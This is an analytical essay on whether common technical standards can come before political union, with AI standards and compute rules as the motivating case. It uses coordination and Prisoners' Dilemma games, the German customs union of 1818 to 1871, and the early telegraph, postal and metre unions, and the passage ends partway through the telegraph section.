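# International coordination on AI standards and compute rules: what earlier common standards suggest about the order of steps

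## What common standards are and what it means to put them first

A standard is a written specification or procedure that many parties use in common. Standards set the length of a metre, the width of a railway track, the design of a gas stove and the capital that a bank must hold. States have many standards in common even though they have no common government. In recent years governments, companies and researchers have proposed common standards for artificial intelligence (AI) and common rules on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Some of these proposals assume that states should agree on technical rules first, and that shared institutions or treaties can follow. This "standards first" view is much older than AI, and states have in effect tried it with tariffs, telegraphs, weights and measures, aircraft and banks.

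Definitions differ on whether a standard can be compulsory. The *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) explains that in World Trade Organization (WTO) law, a standard is voluntary by definition and its compulsory counterpart is called a "technical regulation". Under the engineers' guide to terminology, a standard can be either voluntary or compulsory. This wider definition suits a history of standards because the same text often starts as advice and later becomes law.

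### Kinds of standard, and how they come to bind

Measurement standards define units, so that a kilogram in Lisbon is also a kilogram in Oslo. Mistakes with units can be expensive. NASA lost its $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after a contractor that worked in English units failed to convert one set of figures to metric (Mattli and Büthe 2003, *Setting International Standards*).

Compatibility standards let people combine products from different makers. For example, a phone can join a Wi-Fi network abroad because the phone and the router follow the same specification (Kerry, 2024, *Small Yards, Big Tents*). When fire destroyed much of Baltimore's historic centre in the early twentieth century, fire companies came from as far away as New York but mostly stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Baltimore had hose standards, but they were local (Büthe and Mattli,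 2010, *Standards for global markets*).

Product safety standards limit the harm a thing can do. A standard for gas stoves, for example, sets a design in which the oven's heat will not push parts out of place and start a leak. Standards of conduct describe what people and organisations do. A label on a plank can certify that the forest's owner harvested it sustainably, which no buyer could tell from the wood. A manufacturer who departs from the Wi-Fi specification ends up with a phone that does not connect, whereas a forester who departs from sustainable practice and keeps the label saves money.

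Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it, but legislators and regulators can write it into law. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires member states to base regulations that affect market access on international standards whenever possible. According to Büthe and Mattli, this duty moved much standard-setting to two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together produce about 80 percent of international product standards. A ministry can also make a standard compulsory for its suppliers, without any general law, by buying only conforming goods. An insurer can have much the same effect by refusing to cover warehouses without standard sprinklers.

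Firms may have to follow a standard they never agreed to in order to sell in a foreign market. In 1986 a Japanese product safety association, at the request of the country's young ski industry, set design rules for its safety seal that no foreign ski maker met. The stated reason was that Japanese snow was different. American firms also often have to build to ISO and IEC standards because India and Brazil use those standards in their own regulations.

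### Harmonisation, mutual recognition and equivalence

When two countries' rules differ, an exporter has to satisfy both and often test twice. Carmakers that sold in both the United States and Europe, for instance, had to put the same model through two sets of crash tests because regulators used different dummies.

States can deal with differences between their rules in several ways. Harmonisation replaces the different national rules with one shared rule. Under mutual recognition, each state keeps its own rules but accepts goods or tests approved under the other's. Equivalence is weaker and more one-sided. The importing state accepts a foreign rule if it judges, often case by case, that the rule achieves the same objective as its own. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires WTO members only to give "positive consideration" to each other's requests for equivalence.

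Mutual recognition seems to be difficult for states that want to stay separate, even though none of them has to change a rule. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found only two cases in which states recognise each other's product rules as such: the internal market of the European Union (EU) and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both rely on unusually deep economic integration and on common institutions with high-level political responsibility, and in the EU a court enforces mutual recognition.

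What most governments call a mutual recognition agreement is much narrower. A laboratory in the exporting country tests goods against the importing country's rules, and the importing country accepts the certificate. Even this arrangement is hard to run. The 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU covered six sectors, but only two were working when Correia de Brito and colleagues wrote, and those two accounted for about a fifth of the trade that negotiators had expected the agreement to cover. Two successful cases are a small sample, but they suggest that states accept foreign rules wholesale only after they have built some shared institutions.

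### Two games

Whether a common standard needs an authority to enforce it depends on what a party gains by leaving it. Political scientists usually show this with two simple games.

In the coordination game, two states each choose standard A or standard B. State 1 already uses A at home and State 2 already uses B, so each would rather the other switched. In each cell, State 1's payoff comes first.

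| | State 2 uses A | State 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 uses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| State 1 uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose both states have settled on A. State 2 would have preferred B, but if it switches to B alone, its payoff falls from 2 to 0. If State 1 switches alone, its payoff falls from 3 to 0. Neither state needs an inspector to make it keep using A. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by changing only its own choice.

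Both states choosing B is also an equilibrium. Moving from one agreement to the other takes a point from one state and gives it to the other, so each has a reason to insist on its favourite. If they cannot talk and each gambles on getting its favourite, then in the game's third equilibrium each chooses it three times in five. They fail to match 52 percent of the time and earn 1.2 each on average, less than the 2 that either could have earned by accepting the other's favourite. Electrical plugs present the same problem. A common design would help trade and, in some countries, safety, but whoever switches has to replace every socket.

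The enforcement problem has a different structure, the Prisoners' Dilemma. The states have already agreed on a rule, and each decides whether to comply or cheat.

| | State 2 complies | State 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State 1 cheats | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State 2 complies, State 1 gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If State 2 cheats, State 1 gets 2 by cheating and 1 by complying. State 1 therefore does better by cheating in both cases. The same is true for State 2, so both cheat and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both complied. Signing a promise to comply doesn't change these numbers, so each state still does better by cheating.

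Fining every cheat more than 1 point would make compliance the better choice. But someone must have the power to collect the fine, and no one automatically has that power among separate states.

Repetition is the usual substitute. The states play every year, and each values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's. Each complies until it finds the other cheating, then always cheats. Complying forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while cheating that the other side notices after one year is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Compliance is therefore at least as good when *d* is 1/2 or more. If the other side needs *n* years to notice, the condition becomes *d*ⁿ ≥ 1/2, so with a four-year lag *d* has to be at least about 0.84. An agreement that states would keep under good monitoring can therefore collapse under poor monitoring, even if nothing else changes.

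Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticized scholars for treating the Prisoners' Dilemma as the whole problem of cooperation. He argued that coordination has its own properties and calls for different institutions. Adding more states, for example, harms coordination far less than it harms cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, applied this distinction to standards. They separated standards that address a harm each party is tempted to pass on to others from those that parties benefit from sharing, and argued that the two kinds need different mixes of private and public governance.

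*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) challenges this neat division, arguing that nearly every international agreement involves both problems, one after the other. States rank the many possible versions of a treaty differently, so they must first bargain over the terms and then, in most cases, enforce them. Air traffic guidelines are among the few agreements that are largely self-enforcing.

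Fearon adds that a long future makes enforcement easier, because cheats have more to lose, but also gives states a reason to hold out for better terms, which they will enjoy for longer. In the coordination game above, if State 2 can refuse for a year, earn nothing, and then have B for good, refusing beats accepting A whenever *d* is above 2/3. At *d* = 0.9, State 2 would gain by refusing for as long as three years, provided State 1 then gave way. States patient enough to keep an agreement may therefore take years to reach one. It is safer, then, to treat the two games as stages that most agreements pass through than as labels for whole fields of policy.

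### Whose standard wins

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner argued that bargaining was the stage that mattered most in broadcasting, radio spectrum allocation, telecommunications and remote sensing (the observation of the Earth from satellites). In his account, states disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier (the set of agreements from which no party can gain unless another loses), not about cheating, and national power decided the outcome. No common regime formed where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles, as in broadcasting and remote sensing. States did create common rules where none of them could settle the question alone, as with spectrum, and they changed those rules when power shifted.

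Mattli and Büthe accept the coordination game as a starting point but doubt that state power determines who wins inside standards bodies. ISO and IEC work through technical committees, and each country has one vote at the end. Objections count only if they are backed by technical reasons, and committees do not reopen settled points unless members reject the whole draft. Participants therefore have more influence if they get involved early and represent a united country.

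To test this, Büthe and Mattli surveyed firms in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain in 2001 and 2002, and received 1,385 usable responses. Large majorities of both American and European firms expected standard-setting to keep moving to the international level. But while 93 percent of European firms agreed that standards *should* be developed there first and foremost, only 52 percent of American firms did. American firms also found more often that the first draft of a new standard differed from their existing practices.

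The proposed explanation is how standards bodies are organised. A European country usually has one national standards body, built much like ISO, which passes on news and produces a single position. The United States has hundreds of bodies that compete, earn part of their income by selling their own standards, and share what they know only with their members. In international accounting standards, by contrast, American institutions are better organised and American interests tend to prevail, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), a summary of the same two scholars' book.

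That reversal is good evidence against explaining outcomes by power alone, since the same two economies win in one body and lose in another. It is weaker evidence about small states, because the United States and Europe are close to evenly matched and the survey covered only rich countries. Büthe and Mattli expect firms from poorer countries to have little influence, because taking part requires travel, time and expertise. Krasner's account is probably still the better guide for a small state facing a large one.

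### Where AI fits

Shared vocabulary, test methods and file formats for AI look like the coordination game. Kerry describes a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee whose work includes AI terminology, and a group of content and technology firms working on a common way to authenticate images and other media. A mark of origin is of little use if other people's software cannot read it, so firms have reason to use the same format. Limits on what developers may build, costly safety tests before release, and legal duties that apply above a compute threshold (a set amount of computation or chip capacity) look like the enforcement problem. A developer or state that quietly ignores such a rule gains an advantage over those that obey it.

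Many proposals involve both shared and conflicting interests. Laboratories in two countries can benefit from measuring a model's dangerous capabilities in the same way, yet disagree about whether to withhold the model after a bad result. Kerry also notes that AI standards follow the technology, whereas many mobile phone standards came first and made the technology possible. This weakens the penalty that normally gives developers a reason to follow a compatibility standard. A phone that doesn't meet the Wi-Fi specification can't connect, but a model runs just as well if its developer ignores a risk-management standard.

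### Three claims in one

"Standards first" combines three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that states can agree on common standards without political union, that is, without transferring any decisions to common institutions that can bind them. One clear case would show that this is possible. It is more useful to ask how long agreement took, who had to give way, and whether a powerful state imposed the result.

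A stronger claim is that such standards last without union. Testing it requires a record of what the parties did after a shock, such as a war, a change of government or a good opportunity to cheat. The two games imply different outcomes. Standards that reward matching should survive on their own, while those that reward cheating should decay unless someone watches for it and can respond.

The most ambitious claim is that common standards bring about political union. The order of events alone cannot establish this. The German customs union of 1834 came before the German Empire of 1871, but so did several wars. Testing the claim would require tracing how the standards themselves led states to hand over decisions, and also counting the cases in which states shared standards for generations without moving closer to political union.

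The games offer little support for this last claim. States don't need a common authority if their agreement is self-enforcing. They do need one if they are tempted to cheat, but rules that invite cheating are also the hardest to establish without an authority already in place. Bargaining may be more likely to lead to a common authority, since states that must settle hundreds of standards together could come to prefer a voting rule to a new dispute over each standard. ISO and IEC have had such a rule for decades, but each government remains free to leave the resulting standards out of its laws.

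## The German customs union, 1818 to 1871

In 1834 most of the German states formed the Zollverein, or customs union, which abolished duties on trade among them and set a common tariff on goods from outside. In 1871 they became one empire. Few episodes seem to fit the most ambitious version of "standards first" so well. *A novel institution* (Ploeckl, 2020) describes the Zollverein as the first international customs union and the template for later ones, including the European Union's.

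### From Prussia's tariff to a common one

Germany in 1790 had about 1,800 schedules of tolls and duties, and traders paid most of these charges along roads and rivers or at town gates, not at state borders. *State formation and market integration* (Albers and Pfister, 2023) explains why rulers found them hard to replace. Bavaria tried to introduce a single tariff at its outer border in 1765, but some estates outside Bavaria had old rights to levy tolls there and others had exemptions, and the conflicts ended up in the courts of the Holy Roman Empire. Bavaria could complete the reform only in 1807, a year after the end of the Empire made it fully sovereign. Even within one state, harmonisation was possible only once an authority could overrule the objectors.

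Prussia followed in 1818 with a law that abolished internal tolls and moved duties to the kingdom's outer border. The kingdom lay in two separate blocks, in the east and on the Rhine, with other German states between them and several tiny ones inside. Prussia charged duty on goods bound for these enclaves as if they were Prussian territory and offered their rulers a fixed sum in return, but some rulers resisted for years.

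Three rival groupings formed in 1828. Bavaria and Württemberg set up a southern customs union after years of fruitless talks with their neighbours. Hesse-Darmstadt adopted the Prussian tariff in return for a share of the revenue and of control over customs policy. Most of the states in between, including Saxony, Hanover and Hesse-Cassel, then formed the Central German Commercial Union. This was a defensive pact, and Ploeckl's *The Zollverein and the Formation of a Customs Union* (2010) points out that it was neither a customs union nor a free trade area. Its members promised to keep transit duties low, to improve their roads, and not to join any other customs union while the treaty lasted.

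The pact achieved none of its main aims. Its members could not agree which roads to build first and had little money for any of them. Prussia refused to negotiate with them as a group, signed a trade treaty with the southern union in 1829, and paid two of the pact's members, both small Thuringian principalities, to let a new north-south road through. In 1830 riots broke out in southern Hesse-Cassel, where people blamed their government's tariff policy for their poverty. The government joined the Prussian system in 1831 over its ruler's objections, and he lost his throne that autumn. Hesse-Cassel's departure from the pact connected the two halves of Prussia and split the pact's remaining territory in two.

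The southern union had a different weakness. It was too small to pay its neighbours to join and had little power to hurt them if they refused. It was also expensive to run. Customs administration had cost Bavaria about 25 percent of its customs revenue, and this rose to more than 40 percent when Bavaria extended its border system to its detached territory on the Rhine.

In March 1833 the southern union agreed to merge with Prussia's. Saxony signed eight days later and the Thuringian states in May. The Zollverein came into force on 1 January 1834 with about 23.5 million people, and Baden, Nassau and Frankfurt joined over the next two years. In the north, Hanover and Brunswick responded with a union of their own, which Oldenburg joined in 1836. Brunswick left it in 1841 after a quarrel over the route of a road and joined the Zollverein. Hanover and Oldenburg kept the northern union going until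 1854, when they too joined the Zollverein. Hanover received more than its normal share of the revenue in return for joining.

### How the union worked

The Zollverein had almost no staff of its own. Each member's customs service collected the duties on its stretch of the outer border. After reimbursing the costs of guarding the border, the states divided the revenue by population, and a small office in Berlin calculated what each state owed or was due. A congress of all the members met roughly every three years and could change the tariff only by unanimous vote.

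Sharing customs revenue by population was simple, but it favored some states over others. Saxony was more industrial than most other members and imported more per head, so it paid in more than it got back. Frankfurt, a trading city of 60,000 people, insisted on a fixed sum instead.

Pooling also created an enforcement problem. Saxony had about 1.6 million of the union's 23.5 million people, so it kept fewer than seven of every 100 thalers its officers collected. A state in that position has little reason to pay for honest and energetic customs officers. To address this, the treaties reimbursed border costs and allowed each member to post officials to the others' customs administrations to check their work, though no one could fine a lax member.

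The states adopted a common external tariff, rather than only dropping duties among themselves, because separate tariffs let merchants import through whichever state charged least. Hesse-Darmstadt and Baden tried something close to this in 1824. Hesse-Darmstadt needed revenue and had high tariffs, while Baden lived from trade and had low ones. A Bavarian merchant could therefore enter Baden at the low rate, pass his goods off as Baden's own, and take them into Hesse-Darmstadt without paying again. Baden did nothing about it, and Hesse-Darmstadt cancelled the treaty after a year. Under a common external tariff, merchants could not lower their duties by choosing a different route, so the states no longer had to rely on a member like Baden to stop a practice it was tempted to allow.

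Every full member was formally Prussia's equal, but Prussia limited how many there were. It offered full membership mainly to states with at least 200,000 inhabitants and to important trading cities. Full members were few, so each one's veto carried more weight. The Thuringian states had to pool their membership, and Frankfurt had to share its rights with Nassau.

The veto was also weaker than it looked, because the treaties ran for fixed terms. A member could block a change between renewals, but at renewal it had to accept Prussia's terms or lose its customs union with Prussia. In 1862 Prussia signed a trade treaty with France that lowered duties, and several members objected. Prussia announced that it would not renew the union with any state that rejected the treaty, and by the end of 1864 all the objectors had accepted it.

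### Bargaining with one state at a time

Prussia refused to negotiate with all the other German states at once, though it could have done so through the German Confederation. This loose league, which Austria, Prussia and the other states had founded in 1815, had a mandate to discuss trade, and some members petitioned it to do so. Ploeckl explains Prussia's refusal with a bargaining model that he adapts from the trade economists Philippe Aghion, Pol Antràs and Elhanan Helpman.

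Suppose Prussia wants two states to join it in a customs union. Each state earns 10 if there is no union. If only one joins, the other earns 6, because its merchants have to cross the union's border to reach their customers or the sea.

If Prussia bargains with both states at once, and one refusal ends the talks, each can go back to earning 10, so Prussia has to offer each of them 10. If Prussia bargains with them in turn, it still has to offer the first 10. But once the first has joined, the second would earn only 6 outside the union, so Prussia only has to offer it 6. Prussia then pays 16 in total instead of 20, and the second state, though it joined voluntarily, is 4 worse off than before the union was proposed.

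Ploeckl calls the loss that a union inflicts on those outside it a negative coalition externality. The two states could defend themselves by agreeing that neither will sign alone, as the members of the Central German Commercial Union promised each other. But keeping that promise is itself a Prisoners' Dilemma, because Prussia can offer 11 to whichever state breaks it first and 6 to the other, paying only 17 in total.

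With more states, the order also matters. In Ploeckl's example, a leader faces three states, B, C and D, each of which earns 8 without a union. B's entry hurts the others most, and C's entry hurts D more than D's entry hurts C. The table shows what the leader has to pay each state, in the order it approaches them, and what it keeps out of a joint total of 34.

| How the leader bargains | Paid to the first | Paid to the second | Paid to the third | Kept by the leader |
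|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| B, then C, then D | 8 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| C, then B, then D | 8 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| D, then C, then B | 8 | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The leader should start with the state whose entry hurts the rest most. The union in this example creates no wealth, since the four states earn 34 in total with or without it, and the leader's gain of 9 comes entirely from the other three. Real customs unions presumably create some wealth, but the example shows that the fact that states joined voluntarily does not prove that they all gained.

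Ploeckl then changes one number, so that D earns 5 instead of 2 if it stays out when all the others have joined. Adding D would raise the union's joint total by only 4, less than the 5 D would give up, so the leader stops at three members. Ploeckl sees the northern coastal states in this position. Hanover and Oldenburg could reach world markets through their own or neighbouring ports whatever Prussia did, so in the 1830s Prussia found that they wanted too much in return for joining. Making access to a large AI market conditional on common rules would presumably have the same limit wherever outsiders can sell elsewhere.

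The payoffs in Ploeckl's model are invented, and part of his evidence that staying out hurt states is that Prussia chose to bargain with them one at a time, which is the choice he wants to explain. But some evidence that does not depend on the model shows that some states joined because their position outside was getting worse. In 1829 Saxony and Saxe-Weimar insisted on a clause that would let them leave the Central German pact early if the Prussian and southern unions merged, and Prussia knew about it. Frankfurt's trade fair lost business to nearby Offenbach, which was inside the union, because merchants there avoided two border crossings. Farmers in Nassau lost their markets in neighbouring states, and their anger pushed the government to drop a trade treaty with France that it had signed that same year.

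### Money or nationhood

Two older explanations are based on motives. The nationalist historian Heinrich von Treitschke, writing in 1872, a year after unification, saw the union as the first step towards a united Germany under the wise guidance of the Prussian king. By then it was easy to read the outcome back into the plan, but he was right that politics mattered. When the Prussian finance minister, Friedrich von Motz, listed what to consider in a treaty with Bavaria and Württemberg, he put Prussia's political position in Germany first, the damage to the Central German pact second, and money third. In a memorandum of 1829 he argued that a common customs system would draw the states into a common political one, which is in effect the "standards first" argument. But gaining influence over sovereign neighbours is a smaller aim than abolishing them, and the states that joined certainly did not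 hope to be abolished.

The economic historian Rolf Dumke argued in 1976 that the main motive for the customs union was fiscal. The cost of a customs border is roughly proportional to its length, while revenue depends on the size of the territory behind it. Ludwig Kühne, a senior Prussian official, had proposed a rule of thumb in 1836 that the ratio of border length to area approximates the share of revenue spent on collection. Bavaria's ratio of about 0.25 matches its actual costs well. By this rule, a state with a ratio above 1 would spend more on its customs border than it collected.

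| State | Treaty with Prussia | Border length relative to area |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse-Darmstadt | 1828 | 1.06 |
| Hesse-Cassel | 1831 | 1.13 |
| Bavaria | 1833 | 0.25 |
| Württemberg | 1833 | 0.48 |
| Saxony | 1833 | 0.59 |
| Baden | 1835 | 0.75 |
| Nassau | 1835 | 0.67 |
| Frankfurt | 1836 | 8 |
| Brunswick | 1841 | 2.23 |
| Hanover | 1851 | 0.58 |
| Oldenburg | 1852 | 0.82 |

The savings were real. Hesse-Darmstadt's government calculated in 1830 that membership brought in an extra 280,000 florins a year, almost 5 percent of its budget. But the ratios are poor predictors of when each state joined. Brunswick had far more to save than Bavaria and joined eight years later. Saxony and Hanover had almost the same ratio and signed 18 years apart. The union had almost surrounded Saxony, whereas Hanover had a coast and, until 1837, shared its king with Britain, which did not want a Prussian customs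 union across central Europe. Savings also can't explain why Prussia was willing to subsidise Hesse-Darmstadt. Wolf and Huning, in *How Britain Unified Germany*, likewise explain the union's foundation by geography.

The second half of Dumke's account is hard to reconcile with Treitschke's. Customs revenue went straight to the ruler and parliaments did not control it, so princes who were short of money and afraid of revolution had a special reason to want it. If Dumke is right about this, the customs union helped small rulers stay solvent and independent, and in that respect it may have delayed political union.

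### Coins, pounds and metres

The states also agreed on money and weights, but slowly. The Zollverein essentially took over the Prussian tariff, which charged duties by weight rather than value. Such duties are uniform only if every state uses the same pound, but the union did not fix its customs pound at 500 grams until 1854, twenty years after the tariff came into force. Prussia made this its ordinary pound in 1858. The new pound was exactly half a French kilogram, so the Germans had partly adopted the metric system while keeping the name "pound".

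Coins were further from a common standard. Each state minted its own, and states with the same unit did not always put the same amount of silver in it. In the 1820s Nassau melted down Bavarian coins, used the silver to mint coins that contained less of it, and kept the difference. The southern states ended this in 1837 with a treaty that fixed the silver content of the gulden and made each state's gulden legal tender in all of them. The Dresden convention of 1838 extended fixed exchange rates to the whole customs union, at 1.75 southern gulden to one northern thaler.

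*Institutions, Technology, and Trade* (Keller and Shiue, 2008) describes how the Dresden convention worked in practice. The convention created one common coin, worth two thalers or three and a half gulden, which was legal tender everywhere, but it did not oblige anyone to accept the other bloc's ordinary coins. The common coin was worth too much for everyday purchases and never caught on. People used the Prussian one-thaler piece instead, and shopkeepers in the south came to accept it although no law required them to. The customs union's currencies did not become legal tender throughout the union until a treaty was signed in Vienna in 1857. In this case, the standard that spread was the one the largest state already used, and it gained legal status across the union only 19 years after the convention.

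The German states adopted a single currency and a full set of common measures only after they had a common legislature. The North German Confederation, which Prussia created after defeating Austria, passed a metric law in 1868 and made metric measures compulsory from 1872. The empire introduced a single currency, the mark, in the years after 1871. As sovereign states, they had already agreed on a tariff, fixed exchange rates, a common pound weight and, eventually, mutual acceptance of coins, but they had not given up their separate coinages or jointly replaced their other traditional measures.

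### What the union did for trade

No one recorded trade between the German states well enough to measure it directly, so economists compare grain prices between cities. If wheat costs 18 percent more in one city than in another, the price gap is 0.18. When trade becomes cheaper, merchants buy grain where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which narrows the gap.

*Endogenous Formation of Free Trade Agreements* (Keller and Shiue, 2014) compares wheat prices in 40 cities in 14 German states, every fifth year from 1820 to 1880. Among pairs of cities whose states dropped tariffs against each other in 1834, the average price gap fell from about 0.22 in the decade before to 0.15 in the decade after. Among other pairs, it fell only from 0.17 to 0.16.

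This comparison is suggestive, but states that joined early may have differed from the rest in other ways that also affected prices. Keller and Shiue therefore used distance from the coast to predict when states would join. Southern states had to cross the union's territory to reach the North Sea or the Baltic, so they joined early for a reason that had little to do with how their wheat prices would otherwise have moved. By this method, membership lowered price gaps by about 0.055, a little under a third of the average gap in the 1820s. A simple regression that treats the joining date as random gives 0.014, about a quarter as much.

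The larger figure is probably closer to the truth, though it depends on the untestable assumption that distance from the coast affected price gaps only through membership. Keller and Shiue checked whether the difficulty of building railways, the length of French rule under Napoleon, religion or access to shipping explained the pattern, and none did. Other choices change the estimate more. Leaving out pairs of state capitals lowers it to 0.041, while counting all German trade in wheat as free between 1855 and 1875, when the union charged no duty on it, raises it to 0.166. Keller and Shiue also note that membership went along with fewer currencies and units of weight. The estimate therefore includes the effects of those changes, and nobody can say how much of it the common tariff alone contributed.

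Railways had a larger effect than the customs union. In their earlier paper, which covers 68 markets in Germany and neighbouring countries over the whole nineteenth century, Keller and Shiue estimated the effect of customs liberalisation at about 7 percent and that of a direct train connection at about 13 percent. When they compared currency agreements with trains, they put the currency effect at about 6 percent, but they could not properly separate it from the customs effect because the same pairs of cities usually got both. Comparing railways with customs also slightly understates the union's contribution, since states found it easier to agree on railway routes once they no longer had to worry about tariffs.

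Albers and Pfister studied the period before 1834, using rye prices from 56 German and eight foreign cities to compare 1780 to 1791 with 1816 to 1830. Between those periods, the Napoleonic settlement moved many cities into larger states, mostly for strategic reasons unrelated to grain. It removed the border between 96 pairs of cities no more than 200 kilometres apart, but this by itself made no difference to price gaps. Where the new state also replaced internal tolls with a single external tariff, as in Bavaria and most of Prussia, price gaps fell by 31 percent. In the old Prussian lands, where borders had not moved, they fell by 43 percent after the 1818 law. Hanover, Mecklenburg and Saxony reformed late, and Albers and Pfister found no reliable improvement there.

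Political union without common rules thus achieved nothing for the grain trade. In *Premature Integration?*, Aoki tested whether common rules could help without political union, using annual prices from 79 cities between 1815 and 1833 to study the three groupings of 1828. Membership had no robust effect on price gaps between cities. The southern union was associated with larger gaps, and there was little integration within Prussia's union with the Hessian states. Prices did converge between cities that came under the same government, although this result rests on few pairs. Aoki concludes that coordination by treaty did not reliably lower trade costs without central implementation.

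This reading of the early unions is plausible but incomplete, because the Zollverein also left implementation to its members' own customs services, and Keller and Shiue do find an effect after 1834. Size is one likely difference, since a union of two or three states removes few of the borders that grain has to cross. The unions of 1828 also had at most five years to show results before Aoki's data end. On present evidence, a customs union of separate states could lower trade costs substantially, but only once it included most of the states between the south and the sea.

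### The war of 1866

In June 1866 Prussia and Austria went to war over the leadership of Germany. Austria had never belonged to the customs union, while most of the union's larger members had shared a tariff with Prussia for about thirty years. If common rules create loyalty, the union's members should have been reluctant to fight Prussia.

| | Sided with Austria | Sided with Prussia |
|---|---|---|
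| Members of the customs union | Bavaria, Württemberg, Saxony, Hanover, Baden, Hesse-Darmstadt, Hesse-Cassel, Nassau, Frankfurt | Brunswick, Oldenburg |
| German states outside it | Liechtenstein | Mecklenburg-Schwerin, Mecklenburg-Strelitz, Hamburg, Bremen, Lübeck |

All four German kingdoms in the union besides Prussia sided with Austria, as did Hesse-Darmstadt, which had been Prussia's first partner. The small Thuringian states split, and Luxembourg, a member since 1842, stayed neutral. The northern states that had refused for three decades to join the union sided with Prussia.

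The pattern shows little sign that thirty years of common customs had changed governments' loyalties. It also does not mean that sharing a tariff made states enemies, since the northern states were small and close to Prussia's army, and the southern ones had long looked to Austria to balance Prussia.

The union survived the war, and customs officers kept collecting the common duties during the seven weeks of fighting even though their governments were on opposite sides. This is fairly good evidence for the more modest claim that common standards can survive a shock without political union, although a longer war would have been a harder test.

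Prussia then used its victory to change the rules. It annexed Hanover, Hesse-Cassel, Nassau and Frankfurt and brought the remaining states north of the river Main into the North German Confederation. Bavaria, Württemberg, Baden and the southern part of Hesse-Darmstadt stayed independent. The peace treaties kept their customs agreements with Prussia in force, but either side could end them with six months' notice. In 1867 Prussia offered a new treaty, and the southern governments signed because they needed access to the northern market.

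The new treaty abolished the veto. A customs council of governments now decided by majority, and Prussia held 17 of its 58 votes and could block changes to existing arrangements. A customs parliament, made up of the 297 members of the northern parliament and 85 deputies from the south, voted on tariffs and related taxes. Because these institutions could bind the states, this was full political integration within the union's own field. The dependence that the customs union had created helped bring this about, but the union had run for 33 years before it took this step, and did so only after Prussia had defeated most of the other members in war and removed Austria as an alternative.

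The customs parliament did not unify Germany politically. In the 1868 elections, opponents of closer union with Prussia won most of the southern seats, including all of Württemberg's, and they kept the parliament to customs business. The southern states joined the north politically only in the winter of 1870 to 1871, during a common war against France, and the new empire then absorbed the customs union.

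Even after the empire was founded in 1871, its territory did not match that of the customs union. Luxembourg remained in the customs union until the end of the First World War but never joined the empire. Hamburg and Bremen belonged to the empire from 1871 but entered its customs territory only in 1888, after heavy political pressure from Berlin.

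## Telegraph, post, measures and railways, 1865 to 1914

Prussia needed its neighbours' consent for telegraph lines as well as for its tariff. When it decided in 1848 to link Berlin with the borders of its scattered territory, it had to sign 15 agreements with other German states before the lines could cross their land (International Telecommunication Union, *Paris, 1865*, 2015). Between 1865 and 1875 governments replaced many such agreements with the first standing international unions for telegraphs, post and measurement. No member had the power over the others that Prussia had over its landlocked neighbours, so these unions are a fairer test of whether separate states will agree voluntarily.

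| | Telegraph union, 1865 | Postal union, 1874 | Metre Convention, 1875 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding states | 20 | 22 | 17 |
| What they had in common | Apparatus, operating rules and charges | Flat postage and a right of transit | Prototypes of the metre and kilogram, and a laboratory |
| Votes | One per state, simple majority | One per state | One per state, but treaty changes needed common consent |
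| What a state lacked outside | Through connections at agreed charges | Union postage and guaranteed transit | A share in the prototypes and the laboratory |

### Telegraphs

Telegraph lines at first stopped at the border. In 1852 France and Baden had a joint office at Strasbourg with one clerk from each side. The French clerk copied each telegram from Paris onto a form and handed it to the Baden clerk, who translated it into German and sent it on. At Oderberg, where Prussian and Austrian lines met, Austrian telegrams had priority on even dates and Prussian ones on odd dates. Charges were another obstacle. Carsten Tank Nielsen, who ran Norway's telegraphs, later recalled that administrations kept domestic rates low and balanced their budgets by charging as much as they could for foreign and transit telegrams.

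ITU's *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements* shows that neighbouring states had settled many common telegraph rules among themselves before 1865. Prussia, Austria, Bavaria and Saxony formed a telegraph union in 1850. A year later its members agreed to join their wires physically, use Morse's apparatus on international lines and charge by distance. In 1857 they put lasting provisions in a convention and technical details in separate regulations, so that engineers could update the details without diplomats. France and several of its neighbours formed a western union in 1855 with almost the same rules, and some states then signed further conventions with members of both unions. By the early 1860s a single telegram could come under three conventions in turn, depending on its route.

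In 1865 France invited the states of Europe to Paris to merge these arrangements. It left out Britain, where private companies owned the telegraphs. Some governments had sent two delegates and others one, so the Swiss proposed a single vote for each country. Only 11 of the 63 articles the delegates agreed on were new. The 20 founders promised to connect their busiest cities by direct wires where possible, to keep telegrams secret and to settle accounts in French francs. A published table set the charges, and a single rate for each country generally replaced the old zones. Russia and Turkey could charge more for their distant eastern territories.

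The founders gave up little else. The preamble to the *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris* (1865) left them free to act in everything that did not concern the service as a whole. They adopted Morse's apparatus only provisionally, and under a later revision in ITU's archive they also used the rival Hughes instrument. Any member could refuse private telegrams in cipher to or from its own territory and, as ITU notes, could stop a telegram it considered dangerous to the state.

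The union had no court and could not impose fines. But a state that used a different instrument on its side of the border would have needed clerks to hand telegrams across a table again, delaying its own merchants' messages as well as everyone else's. Overcharging was more tempting, because a state in the middle of Europe could earn money from telegrams that had to cross it. Other members could check the agreed charges, which were published, and each government could choose the route for its own telegrams. This gave some protection where a second route existed.

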